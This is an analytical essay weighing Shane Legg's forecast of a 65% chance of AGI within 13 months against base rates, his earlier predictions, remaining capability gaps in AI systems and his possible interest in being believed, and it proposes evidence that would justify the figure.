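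Laplace's rule gives a base rate of about 1.5% for the next 13 months, and Davidson's central version gives about 0.3%. Moving from these to 65% takes likelihood ratios of about 120 and 620, respectively. Both rules are of limited use here because they ignore what people have learned about AI since 1956, and because Legg's bar for AGI is lower than Davidson's. Legg's own 2011 curve is a fairer starting point. Given no AGI by November 2026, it implies about a 15% chance by the end of 2027 and 27% by the end of 2028. Moving from 15% to 65% takes a likelihood ratio of about 10.

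The evidence from that month included a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which VentureBeat says the mathematician Levent Alpöge developed with Anthropic's Claude in about six weeks. Three days after that proof was released, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a computer-checked proof of a major conjecture about algebraic complexity. But these results reflect AI's strongest abilities, and Legg's test depends on a system's weakest ordinary one. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is only slightly more likely if AI is about to stop failing at everyday tasks than if it isn't.

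The gaps Legg named in December 2025 are more relevant. He said AI was poor at learning new skills over a long period, as a person does in a new job, and unreliable at reasoning about pictures, such as judging which of two cars is bigger when one is further away. He expected a long tail of other weaknesses. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) scored models against a well-educated adult and found the same unevenness, with long-term memory especially weak. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released 29 months later, scored 57%. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in early 2029. Progress has been faster since, but a model could average 100% and still have failures that a determined team can find.

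The number of remaining gaps affects the estimate more than any single gap does. If four independent gaps each had a 90% chance of closing in time, the chance that all four would close is 0.9^4, or 66%. With ten gaps, it would be 35%. An estimate of 65% is therefore reasonable if few gaps remain, or if one advance, such as a good method for continual learning, would close most of them together.

Legg relies on personal judgement supported by a trend argument. He told Patel that he formed his view around 2001, after reading the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He expected computing power and data to grow exponentially, and researchers to find algorithms to exploit them and, in the 2020s, to train systems on more data than a person meets in a lifetime. That argument did well at predicting when AI would become powerful, but it doesn't predict when AI will stop failing at everyday tasks. Commenting on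 Legg's *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), the researcher Carl Shulman objected that a 90% range as narrow as 2018 to 2036 needed an explanation of why other experts disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he had asked gave similar estimates, and admitted that this was probably a biased sample.

Legg's forecasts have been good on direction but a little early on dates. In 2009 he predicted that the fastest supercomputer would reach about 10^18 calculations a second by 2020. The fastest machine that year reached a little under half that speed, and the first machine on the official ranking to pass 10^18 did so in 2022. In 2011 he expected a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language within eight years. The closest match, DeepMind's Gato, also appeared in 2022. AGI did not arrive in 2025, the year he thought most likely, but his 90% range extends another ten years.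 Todd reads a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. Applying that rule to Legg's 13 months would give a date between the end of 2027 and early 2030.

Legg has an interest in being believed, since his employer sells AI and benefits if customers and investors think AGI is close. In September he launched the DeepMind Institute to widen public discussion of AGI, and it will attract more attention if AGI seems near. But there are also reasons not to discount his estimate heavily. He published his dates before he co-founded DeepMind, and he contradicted executives at Nvidia and OpenAI who said AGI had already arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He can also see models that the public can't, so his decision to revise his estimate after so many years is some evidence.

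If that decision and the November results together have a likelihood ratio of 2, they raise the 15% from his 2011 curve to 26% and the 28% from his September forecast to 44%. On public evidence, a figure between 26% and 44% is easier to defend than 65% for the literal deadline. Legg's figure should not surprise a reader who already accepts the AI Futures Project's 35% to 65% chance of an AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028, because such a system would have few ordinary failures left.

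Three findings by the middle of 2027 would together justify an estimate of 65%. A system would have to match typical people on a published set of tests, run by outsiders, that covers all ten faculties. It would also have to learn an unfamiliar office job over several weeks about as well as a new employee. And outside teams would have to take weeks to find an ordinary task it fails, when the same teams took only hours with the previous model.
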